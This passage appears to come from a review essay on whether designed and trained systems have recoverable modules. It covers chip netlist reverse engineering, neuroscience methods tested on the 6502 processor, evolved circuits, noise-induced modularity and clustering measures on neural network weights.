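Even a perfect register score would leave most of the designed hierarchy unknown. Meade and colleagues' methods and DANA recover sets of flip-flops, and the scores don't cover how registers were grouped into modules or how modules were nested. They also leave out the logic gates, which make up the majority of most chips. For example, the AES netlist that Albartus and colleagues made with Design Compiler has 144,303 gates and only 6,720 flip-flops.

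The answer keys have limits too. Albartus and colleagues built theirs automatically by grouping flip-flops with matching names, and they call the resulting groups "just approximations". If synthesis removes a flip-flop, its name is missing from the netlist, so its absence does not lower the score. Meade and colleagues note that a signal may belong to two words after synthesis merges duplicates, whereas the usual form of NMI requires each signal to belong to exactly one group. They also warn that the source code may allow more than one reasonable answer key for the same netlist.

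Albartus and colleagues showed how an analyst could get from registers to modules. They knew from public documentation that OpenTitan includes the AES-256 cipher, the SHA-256 hash function and HMAC, which uses the hash function to authenticate messages. These algorithms call for registers of 128, 256 and 512 bits. When the researchers drew only the registers of those sizes and the connections between them, the registers formed four separate groups. One contained two 256-bit and two 128-bit registers, which suggested AES. Another contained one 512-bit and two 256-bit registers, which suggested SHA-256. The other two groups were single registers that matched neither algorithm.

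The researchers then used the connections to work out what individual registers did. In the AES group, one 256-bit register fed back into itself and influenced a 128-bit register, which sent nothing back. A key register should behave this way, because the key affects the data but not vice versa. The researchers did not find the HMAC registers until they included everything that fed the hash function, when the registers appeared as 24 separate 32-bit registers. OpenTitan's specification confirmed almost all of these conclusions.

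This result does recover designed modules, but only part of it came from DANA. The researchers knew which algorithms to look for and how large the registers should be, and they drew the module boundaries themselves. Ciphers are also unusually easy targets, because their specifications fix the sizes of many registers. The same approach narrowed the search for the program counter, the register that tracks a processor's position in its program, from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 candidate registers, which an analyst would still have to examine.

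Other researchers try to find whole modules automatically by clustering densely connected gates, much as interpretability researchers cluster the weights of neural networks. In a 2016 study by Couch and others, which Meade and colleagues discuss, some clusters contained pieces of different designs. Either those designs used similar circuitry or the method made mistakes, but nobody examined the mixed clusters closely enough to find out which.

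### Counting the gates that a program can explain

Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, worked on the gates instead. Their software compares the function of small pieces of logic, with up to six inputs each, to a library of common functions, such as the carry output of a full adder. Because it compares functions and not wiring, it can recognize an adder bit that synthesis has built in an unusual way. It then joins matching pieces that share a control signal or pass a signal along a chain, to form multi-bit adders, multiplexers and other components. Further procedures look for counters, registers and small memories.

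The software may propose tens of thousands of components for a large chip. These components often share gates, so the software solves an optimization problem to choose a non-overlapping set that includes as many gates as possible. The fraction of gates in this set is called the coverage.

Coverage on eight test netlists ranged from 45 to 93 per cent. It was above 70 per cent on the three largest, which consist mostly of repeated logic for handling data. It was lower on the smaller ones, where irregular control logic takes up more of the circuit. Subramanyan and colleagues chose to focus on the data-handling parts, so they did not expect full coverage.

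They also analysed a much larger commercial chip with 375,090 logic elements and reported 68 per cent coverage. The percentage refers to the gates that remained after a first simplification step had removed buffers, delays and similar elements, about 55 per cent of the total. Leaving these elements out is fair because they compute nothing, but the figure therefore does not measure coverage of the original circuit. The researchers also knew from a datasheet that the chip had seven cores. Each core had its own reset input, and by tracing these inputs they could assign about 95 per cent of the gates to a core, with only 176 gates assigned to more than one. This recovered the top level of the hierarchy with very little ambiguity, but it depended on separate reset inputs, which many chips lack, and on knowing from the datasheet what to look for.

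Meade and colleagues mainly criticize this work for not showing how much of the coverage is correct. The criticism is partly fair, because coverage cannot show whether the components match the modules that the designer wrote. The software also chooses among overlapping components by counting gates, which does not favor the designer's division. But many of the procedures test a component's function, so a circuit that the software labels an adder should add.

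Karadağ and colleagues object that the approach assumes the netlist is already perfectly divided into modules that are not yet identified. This objection seems too strong, since the software starts from an unstructured netlist and generates its own candidate modules. On the commercial chip, however, the slowest procedures could not finish until the researchers had divided the circuit into its cores.

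### How much work still falls to people

The iPhone study gives an idea of the effort involved when the correct structure isn't known in advance. Klix and colleagues assigned 4,570 of the 5,496 gates in the cleaned-up netlist, or 83 per cent, to some structure. Automatic methods assigned 3,251 gates, about 59 per cent of all gates in the netlist, and the researchers assigned the other 1,319 by hand, including 631 gates of control logic. They also used an extended version of DANA that accepts registers an analyst has already identified, because the original sometimes mixed control flip-flops into data registers.

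The researchers knew the structures but could not yet explain what the chip did. To get around the interwoven control logic, they placed a small circuit board between the chip and the phone's main board, recorded the signals going in and out, and replayed them in a simulation of the netlist, where they could see which operations took place at each moment. After weeks of tracing data through the simulation, they wrote a program that reproduced the recorded outputs. A signal-processing specialist worked out from this program that the chip continually corrected the movement of the phone's vibration motor.

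The match with the recorded outputs is good evidence that they had understood what the chip computes, at least for the inputs they recorded. It does not show whether their structures were the ones Apple's engineers wrote. The analysis took months, much of it spent building tools.

To check their approach against a known answer, Klix and colleagues repeated it on a small public signal-processing design of 1,025 gates. The extended DANA recovered the registers perfectly, with an NMI of 1.00, and the automatic methods assigned more than 95 per cent of the gates to structures. Within a few days, an expert who had not been told the design's function identified it and drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one. Such a diagram is closer to a designer's own description than any register score is. However, the design was small and very regular. On six test designs that included processors,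 the software could confirm between 1 and 91 per cent of the logic gates as arithmetic, with an average of 32 per cent.

### How far the published results can be trusted

In their 2026 survey, Karadağ and colleagues find that research still concentrates on the early stages, such as grouping gates and identifying small components. Few researchers have studied how to combine those components into an account of what the chip does. The only method in the survey for the final step, interpreting that account, is manual analysis by experts.

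The survey also criticizes the conditions under which researchers test their methods. Almost all assume an error-free netlist, although recovering one from images of a chip regularly introduces errors. Some test only arithmetic circuits, which avoids the irregular control logic that causes the most trouble. Others use netlists in which synthesis has not merged logic across module boundaries. This makes the task much easier, because each module's logic is still intact and only its label is missing. Karadağ and colleagues cite one paper as an example of this last problem and do not say how common it is. The DANA tests were more demanding because they used flattened netlists optimized for area.

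Independent checks are also scarce. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 187 papers and tried to repeat the main results of every one that had released software or data. They succeeded with seven. That is 4 per cent of all the papers surveyed, many of which had released nothing, and 39 per cent of the 18 that came with working software and testable results. The failures mostly came from missing test data or scoring tools, and do not show that the original results were wrong. Karadağ and colleagues could not reproduce DANA's results but did reproduce those of the iPhone study. Three of them had also worked on the iPhone study, so that check was not fully independent.

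*A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes a shift from manual work to graph theory and machine learning. Newer methods may well do better than DANA, but without shared test designs it is hard to say by how much. In the experiments, programs often recover registers and common arithmetic components, but nobody has shown that a program can restore the full module tree of a realistic chip.

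### Neuroscience methods on a known processor

The methods so far all rely on knowledge of how engineers build chips. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) investigated how much of a chip one could understand with the methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They chose a processor because researchers can run any experiment on it and already know how it works, whereas no one has a full account of a brain to check results against.

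Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and an Atari games console. The chip's known design, against which results can be checked, has several levels, as shown in slides from a talk on the study, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* At the top are a set of registers, a unit for arithmetic and logic, and units that fetch and decode instructions. Further down are one-bit adders, then individual gates, and finally the transistors that make up each gate. Benster writes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that Jonas and Kording's standard for success was the kind of description that would satisfy an electrical engineer, which divides the processor into parts.

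The researchers used a simulation that reproduces the chip transistor by transistor, accurately enough to run the original games. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's behaviours. They analysed the transistors' activity as if it were neurons firing, looked for correlations in it, and examined how the transistors were connected. In lesion experiments, they disabled transistors and observed which games still ran. Marginal Revolution's *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), a commentary on an early version of the paper, highlights that the loss of certain transistors crashed one game but left the other two working.

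The processor has no part dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, though a result like this in a brain might lead a researcher to conclude that the damaged part is responsible for that one behaviour. A game is a program stored outside the processor, and all three games use the same set of basic instructions. A transistor whose loss crashes only one game presumably supports some operation that this game needed during the test and the others did not. For example, if one game subtracts to keep score and another never subtracts, damage to the subtraction circuitry will affect only the first. If a second transistor were essential only to the other game, the two lesions would form a double dissociation, even though neither transistor would belong to a module for playing a game.

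Jonas and Kording conclude in their abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Classic Video Game System Used to Improve Understanding of Brain*, that the methods found interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe the processor's hierarchy. They suggest that neuroscience may have the same problem however much data it collects. A shortage of data cannot explain this result, since the simulation gave access to every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording recommend testing such methods on systems like the 6502, where researchers can check the answer, before relying on them elsewhere.

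Hardware reverse engineers know that a chip is likely to contain registers, adders and multiplexers, and they know what each looks like as a circuit. This knowledge gives them an advantage even without better data. DANA looks for registers because engineers use them, and Subramanyan and colleagues' software can find an adder because its library contains one. The methods that Jonas and Kording borrowed from neuroscience have no such list of expected parts.

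The 6502 experiment does not show that lesions are useless for finding functional modules, because it tested only one processor on three behaviours. Each behaviour was a whole game, which is a poor match for how the processor divides its work. Lesions might have revealed the arithmetic unit if the experiment had tested separate tasks, such as adding two numbers or copying a value from memory. But to choose those tasks, an experimenter would already need a good idea of the system's subtasks.

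## When modules appear without a designer: experiments in evolution and training

In every recovery experiment so far, somebody had designed the chip, so there had once been modules to find. Researchers can also use an evolutionary algorithm to produce circuits that nobody designed. The algorithm starts with random candidates, scores each one on a task, and builds the next generation by copying the better ones with small random changes, called mutations. The score normally measures only how well a candidate performs, not whether it has modules. Researchers can repeat these experiments under different conditions to find out when modules appear.

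### A circuit evolved on a real chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) reports the first use of evolution directly on an FPGA. The circuit had to distinguish 1 kHz and 10 kHz square-wave tones by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson provided no clock, which would have made it easy to time the waves. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, each of which computes a simple logic function and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one wave of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer.

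A string of 1,800 bits set the cells' functions and connections, with 18 bits for each cell. The program kept a population of 50 strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no errors that Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

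To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. He then fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm, in effect running a long series of lesion experiments. This left 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work worse, in one case much worse. He thought they might influence their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

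A netlist of this circuit would omit some of the interactions it depends on. The circuit also lacks most of the landmarks that reverse engineers use. The evolved circuits did not use the flip-flops in the cells, so DANA would have no flip-flops to group. Thompson contrasts the result with ordinary hierarchical design, in which engineers restrict how the parts interact. His program had no such restrictions, and he was not surprised by the lack of modularity, because nothing in the 1,800-bit code favoured modular circuits.

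This freedom also made the circuit dependent on its surroundings. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during evolution, but made some errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

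Researchers later explained part of how the circuit works and drew it as a logic diagram with three connected parts. While the input is high, the feedback loops in the first two parts settle to fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds. When the input drops again, the first part oscillates in a way that depends on how long the input was high. The other two parts turn these differences in oscillation into a steady output within 200 nanoseconds. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths between the parts, where they seem to alter the signals' delays.

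The researchers could not explain how the circuit retains the length of the pulse. They detected no activity during the pulse, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip. An analyst can say what some of the circuit's parts do, so it is less tangled than its wiring suggests, but no one knows where in the circuit its central function, timing, takes place.

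Distinguishing two tones also has no obvious subtasks. Even an optimizer with a strong tendency to build modules might not have produced any here, so the experiment gives little evidence about tasks that do divide into clear subtasks.

### Goals that change

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used tasks of that kind in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The circuits had four input bits, and there were two possible goals:

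(*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*)

(*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)

Both goals contain the same two XOR subproblems and differ only in how the answers are combined. An engineer would build one block for each XOR and a third to combine their outputs.

Evolution did not produce this arrangement when the goal was fixed. *Facilitated Variation* reports the same result for later experiments with NAND circuits, which were non-modular even though the goal could be broken down into two XORs and an OR. A circuit's score was the fraction of input combinations for which it gave the correct output.

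One reason is that separation can be wasteful. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* gives the example of a circuit that must check whether *x* equals *y* and *w* equals *z*. Evolution found a non-modular circuit with 11 gates, the fewest possible for this function. A circuit built from textbook blocks takes 12 gates, five for each comparison and two for the AND. Synthesis tools remove module boundaries for the same reason.

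*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* notes that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones. In simulations, even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because so many mutations connect two modules that at least one of these mutations nearly always raises the score.

Kashtan and Alon then switched between the two goals every 20 generations, and modular circuits evolved. After a switch, a circuit with a separate block for each XOR needs changes only in the block that combines the answers, while a circuit that mixes the subproblems may need changes throughout. Over many switches, the descendants of easily adapted circuits take over the population. Kashtan and Alon found the same effect in small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on a "retina" of eight pixels.

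According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, changing goals produce modules only when they change at certain rates, and in some types of network they don't produce modules at all. Each change must also recombine the same subproblems, and it is unclear how often goals in natural environments change this way. The goals can vary in space instead of time. In the paper on extinctions, modular circuits evolved when neighbouring populations had different but related goals and some of the populations died out. When all the populations had the same goal and none died out, the circuits were non-modular.

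### A cost on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) obtained modules without changing the goal. They used the eight-pixel retina, which can show 256 patterns. Certain patterns count as objects on the left half, and slightly different ones count as objects on the right. The network had to report whether each half contained an object.

In the control experiments, only the share of correct answers affected a network's chances of reproducing. In the others, the algorithm also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This second criterion applied only a quarter of the time, so that correct answers mattered more. Clune and colleagues ran each version 50 times, for 25,000 generations of 1,000 networks. To measure how quickly networks adapted, they took networks that solved the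 task perfectly and changed the question from whether there were objects on both sides to whether there was an object on either side, or the reverse.

| Result | Correct answers only | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a neuron that solves each half of the task | 0% | 39% |
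| Median generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The software looks for the grouping with the highest *Q*, so it will find some apparent structure even in a random network. The *Q* of 0.18 in the control runs therefore does not mean that those networks had weak modules. The difference in *Q* between the two versions of the experiment is more useful, and it is large and consistent. The third and fourth rows add evidence that the groups often matched the subtasks, although Clune and colleagues did not disable the groups to see what each one did. In 44 per cent of the runs with a connection cost, the two sides did not separate.

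To see why selecting for correct answers alone was not enough to produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection penalty and modularity. Perfect networks existed throughout, including many that were non-modular and had high penalties. Selection for correct answers does not favor one perfect network over another. But nearly all the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were modular. Penalizing connections therefore steers evolution towards networks that are usually modular, even though modularity itself is not rewarded.

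Several control experiments narrow down the cause. Penalizing the number of connections gave similar results to penalizing their length. Placing the inputs in random positions still gave a median *Q* of 0.35, so the modules did not depend on the left and right inputs starting out apart. Using a random number as the second selection criterion did not produce modules, and neither did making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. The networks apparently kept the connections they used unless selection penalized those connections.

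The connection cost also raised *Q* on a task that required information from the whole retina and could not be divided into left and right subtasks. The modules were less pronounced there, but the result shows that a network can develop structural modules without any matching subtasks. A high *Q* in a trained network could therefore reflect pressure to use fewer connections rather than a division of labour.

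The connection cost also led to separate modules on two other tasks, one with five separate XOR problems and one with XOR problems nested inside one another. Networks evolved a module for each separable problem in nearly every run, compared with almost none for the control. Clune and colleagues also mention another group that found the same effect when optimizing the layout of communication networks on chips. On its own, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at the best switching rate, and combining the two raised modularity further.

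### Noise in networks trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent, unlike evolution, does not rely on random mutations. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested whether it would produce modules when trained on a highly modular task. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a randomly generated function of just one input. The ideal network would therefore consist of four small, separate networks. The network they trained had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons each, so training could either mix the four streams or keep them separate.

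Without noise, training led to a non-modular network. The early layers mixed the four inputs and later layers separated them again, so the outputs were correct. Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the neurons' activations during training. The variance of the noise, a measure of its size, depended on the neuron's activation *h*:

variance = *σ*² · |*h*|^*α*

where *σ* sets the overall strength. If *α* is 0, the noise is additive, meaning that it is equally strong in silent and active neurons. If *α* is 1, the variance grows in proportion to the activation, as in Poisson noise, which resembles the irregular firing of some real neurons. If *α* is 2, the noise is multiplicative, and doubling the activation doubles the typical size of the noise.

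The networks with additive noise were as mixed as the ones without noise. With Poisson or multiplicative noise, the weights formed four clear groups. The researchers identified these groups by comparing which neurons in the previous layer fed each neuron. In this task the groups are functional as well as structural modules, because each carries one input to one output and so performs one subtask.

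The explanation lies in how much error the noise adds to the output. For a single hidden layer, Qian and colleagues derive

added error = *σ*² · Σ *w*² |*h*|^*α*

where the sum runs over all connections from the hidden layer to the outputs, *w* is the weight of the connection and *h* is the activation of the hidden neuron it comes from. Training with noise makes the network reduce this sum as well as its ordinary error.

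A network with two inputs shows what this means for modules. Suppose that it only has to copy *x*₁ and *x*₂ to its two outputs and that its two hidden neurons are linear. In the separate design, each neuron carries one input. In the mixed design, one neuron carries (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and the other (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2, and the output weights undo the mixing. Both designs copy the inputs perfectly. If *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, the noise adds the following errors, in units of *σ*²:

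| Noise | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (*α* = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson (*α* = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative (*α* = 2) | 1 | 1 |

Additive noise penalizes both designs equally, so training does not favour separating the inputs. Poisson noise favours separation here, but only because one input is zero. If both inputs are 1, the mixed design adds an error of 1.41 and the separate design adds 2. Qian and colleagues found a matching pattern in experiments, where a linear network developed modules under Poisson noise when only one input was active at a time.

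Multiplicative noise leaves a tie in the linear example, and the linear networks in the experiments did not form modules under it. Modules did form in networks whose neurons used a leaky ReLU, a non-linear function that passes positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a tenth of their size. Functions that level off for large inputs gave much weaker modules. The mathematics for non-linear networks is only approximate, so the evidence that they form modules comes mainly from the experiments.

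The formula also explains why weight decay, a common training technique, produced no modules. Weight decay continually shrinks all the weights, which is equivalent to adding the sum of their squares to the loss. With *α* = 0, the noise adds exactly this sum to the error, so weight decay has the same effect as additive noise. Dropout, another common technique, switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Switching off a neuron with activation *h* is like adding noise of −*h*, so the noise grows with the activation. Dropout did produce modules when Qian and colleagues switched off 5 per cent of the neurons at a time.

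They also obtained modules without noise by adding a penalty to the loss that multiplies each squared weight by the squared activation of the neuron it comes from. With this penalty, the networks separated the streams even when the task required some mixing. When two of the inputs had to be combined at the start, the first layer combined them and the later layers had four separate streams. When two results had to be combined at the end, only the last layer mixed them.

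*Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports a similar contrast in evolution. When the goals were modular, mutations that multiplied the strength of an interaction by a random number led to modules, while mutations that added a random number did not. Multiplying a value near zero leaves it near zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak. This mechanism differs from that of noisy neurons, but in both cases, whether a modular task produced modules depended on how the randomness scaled.

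In this experiment, stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate, and the main experiments used a strength that roughly balanced the two. Separation also required a lot of data, because a network needs training examples that are close together in every dimension to discover that an output does not depend on an input. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as *D* · *m*^*D*, where *D* is the number of separate streams and *m* is the number of examples that one stream would need. If *m* were 10, two streams would take about 200 examples and four would take about 40,000. Their experiments confirmed that the requirement grows exponentially, which makes it hard to say what would happen on a task with hundreds of subtasks.

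### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can give the same perfect answers and still differ greatly inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare pairs of small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the whole picture. Each hidden neuron also has an activation at every position, so researchers can display the neuron as a picture too and see how the image builds up from layer to layer.

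One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed 15 pictures, the visitor chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that generated them. The networks started small and occasionally gained new neurons and connections. Visitors usually had no particular picture in mind, and they could publish a result for others to develop further. Kumar and colleagues chose three results: a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

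For each picture, they converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same calculation. They then gave a second network with the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. Because the architectures matched, gradient descent could in principle reach the evolved solution. The trained network drew a skull that looked the same as the original.

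The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull do not become symmetrical until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it computes one thing, such as half of a symmetrical face, in several unconnected ways, and "entangled" because things that ought to be independent affect each other.

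The researchers also changed individual weights to see how each affected the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained networks mostly distorted the whole picture. The paper shows selected examples, but the researchers published the full set and say the selection represents most weights fairly.

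The trained network might still have clean parts in the form of subspace modules, which do not show up in single neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this by using principal component analysis to find the main directions in each layer, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained skull still looked disorganized and the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, which makes a simple hidden order less likely. However, the researchers judged the pictures by eye, and the main directions in a layer need not be the ones that separate its subtasks. They also did not try to disable one feature of the skull while preserving the others, which would test for functional modules directly.

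A fractured network can still be modular. If a network had one part for the left half of the skull and an independent part for the right half, it would be fractured because it computes the same shape twice, but an experimenter could still disable either half alone. Only entanglement, not fracture, counts against functional modules.

The cause of the difference is uncertain, because Picbreeder and the trained networks differed in several ways at once. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything that looked like a skull, so later pictures inherited it. Human visitors may have favoured symmetrical pictures and so in effect selected for order inside the network. The gradual growth of Picbreeder's networks may have helped too. Kumar and colleagues think that the lack of a fixed target mattered more than the choice of algorithm. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same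 type of evolutionary algorithm was given Picbreeder images as targets and produced much larger networks than the originals. That fits Kashtan and Alon's finding that a fixed goal leads to non-modular circuits.

The trained skull is also an extreme case. Its network was trained to reproduce a single picture exactly, so computing the symmetry once would not have lowered its loss. The comparison shows that gradient descent can reach a perfect result without finding the orderly solution, but three pictures are too few to establish how often this happens in networks trained on millions of varied examples.

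### Which pressures large-scale training contains

In these experiments, a modular task was not enough to produce modules. Many different networks can solve such a task equally well, and most of them mix the subtasks. Modules appeared when mixing had a further disadvantage, which was either more relearning after each change of goal, a penalty for each connection, or extra accumulated noise. Whether to expect modules in large neural networks therefore depends partly on whether their training also puts mixing at a disadvantage. None of these experiments trained a large language model, so any answer involves some extrapolation.

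Weight decay is the pressure most clearly present in training, since engineers use it routinely. It did not produce modules in the experiments by Qian and colleagues, and their formula explains why. Dropout did produce modules, but engineers do not always use it, and a result from a network with 32 neurons per layer may not hold for a transformer.

Standard neural network training largely lacks a penalty on connections. In a fully connected layer, the computer multiplies by every weight, including those close to zero, so leaving a connection unused saves no computation. Weight decay penalizes large weights, but a network can keep that penalty low while still using many connections with small weights. Researchers can add a penalty on connections deliberately, for example by training networks with few non-zero weights or by rewarding clusters. Even then, few connections do not guarantee modules.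 When Qian and colleagues used a penalty that drove most weights to zero, a simple linear network became sparse but not modular.

It is harder to judge whether language models train under changing goals. A language model learns from text on many subjects, and many of the tasks in it share subtasks, such as adding numbers. In this respect its training resembles Kashtan and Alon's experiments with changing goals. But their circuits had 20 generations to adapt to each goal before it changed, while a language model usually learns from a mixture of subjects at every step, which may act more like one large fixed goal. None of these studies tested which description is more accurate.

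Kumar and colleagues suspect that learning everything at once encourages fracture. They argue that if a model is trained on calculus before it can do arithmetic reliably, it may develop separate shortcuts for the arithmetic in calculus problems. They also consider the opposite possibility, that with enough examples one shared mechanism eventually becomes the better solution. For example, a network trained on trillions of skull images might learn that skulls are symmetrical. They propose this as an experiment but have not run it.

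Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models comes mostly from inconsistent answers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. The researchers overstate this result when they call it clear evidence that the model used different procedures for the two sums. A single procedure could also fail if the model passed it the wrong numbers, or if something later in the model altered the result. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not show whether it has one procedure for adding or just better coverage of separate cases.

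Stronger evidence would come from following how structure develops in large networks during training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most interpretability research leaves this out. Researchers typically analyse one model, often at a single point in training, and describe what it computes without asking why training produced that computation. One exception they cite is an experiment in which the complexity of the sentences in the training data determined whether language models learned hierarchical grammatical rules or superficial shortcuts. However, a model can follow a hierarchical rule without having a hierarchy of parts.

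## What the weights of trained networks show

Most of the networks in the last section were small ones that researchers built to find out what causes modules. Other researchers search the weights of ordinary trained networks, where any structural modules should be visible. They look for parts much as hardware researchers cluster the densely connected gates of a netlist.

### Measuring clusters in a network

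*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) reports an early systematic search of this kind. It represents a network as a graph with one node per neuron. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is instead a channel, meaning all the neurons that apply the same filter. The graph omits the data and the signs of the weights.

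Software then divides the nodes into *k* groups, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, and scores the result with the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

Here *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group *X*ᵢ. The volume, vol(*X*ᵢ), is the sum of the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Without the division by volume, the software could get a low score just by cutting off one weakly connected neuron.

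Suppose a network has two groups. The edges inside each group have a total strength of 9, and the edges between the groups have a total strength of 2. Each group's volume is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.1, which means that on average 10 per cent of a group's connection strength leads out of the group.

Finding the grouping with the lowest n-cut is impractical in a large graph, so Filan and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering. This method uses the graph to calculate a short list of coordinates for each neuron, placing strongly connected neurons close together. It then groups nearby neurons. The main experiments used 12 groups.

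### Why the score needs a null model

A low n-cut can arise without any learned organization. If a few weights are much larger than the others, the software can draw its groups around them, even when their positions are random. Pruning, in which engineers set the smallest weights to zero and continue training, strengthens this effect. Filan and colleagues pruned 90 per cent of the weights in some of their networks. They then shuffled the weights of networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, which destroyed any arrangement produced by training. After shuffling, the average n-cut was 10.17 for unpruned networks and 9.18 for pruned ones.

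The shuffled networks are the null model. Each has the same weights in each layer as the trained network, but in random positions. Filan and colleagues made 50 shuffled copies of most networks and counted a trained network as clusterable if its n-cut was lower than that of all 50. This would happen by chance about once in 51 attempts.

### Results for image networks

Filan and colleagues tested several types of image classification network, and the table shows some of their results. Each percentage is an n-cut divided by 12, which is the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group.

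| Network and training data | Training | Trained | Shuffled | Runs that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Standard | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Standard | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0 of 5 |
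| Small convolutional, digits | Dropout and pruning | 85.6% | 83.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional (VGG), small photographs | Dropout | 73.7% | 69.0% | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional (VGG), small photographs | Dropout and pruning | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks gave the most consistent result. Across two image datasets, with and without dropout and pruning, the trained network was more modular than every shuffled version of it in all 40 runs. Dropout and pruning together widened the gap between the trained and shuffled networks from about 1 percentage point to more than 7. This fits the experiments by Qian and colleagues, in which dropout also produced modules.

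Penalizing large weights had inconsistent effects. With weight decay, only 7 of 20 runs of the fully connected networks beat every shuffle. In the small convolutional networks, all 10 runs with weight decay and no pruning did so, compared with only 3 of the 40 runs with standard training or dropout. Networks trained with weight decay occasionally had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues considered these scores misleading and retrained the networks until the problem went away.

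They also tested six well-known networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Five were more clustered than all 100 of their shuffled copies, and the sixth, Inception-V3, was more clustered than 99. Some margins were very small. In ResNet-50, 34.4 per cent of a group's connection strength led out of the group, compared with 34.9 per cent after shuffling. Inception-V3 had the lowest share, 24.2 per cent, but its shuffled copies had 24.5 per cent, so its clusters come almost entirely from the architecture its engineers designed.

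The study gives good evidence that training often leaves more structure in the weights than chance would, but the structure is weak. In the fully connected networks, most of the connection strength still crosses the boundaries between groups. In Simon's nearly decomposable building, by contrast, about 2 per cent of the heat flow crosses the walls between rooms.

### Whether the clusters correspond to subtasks

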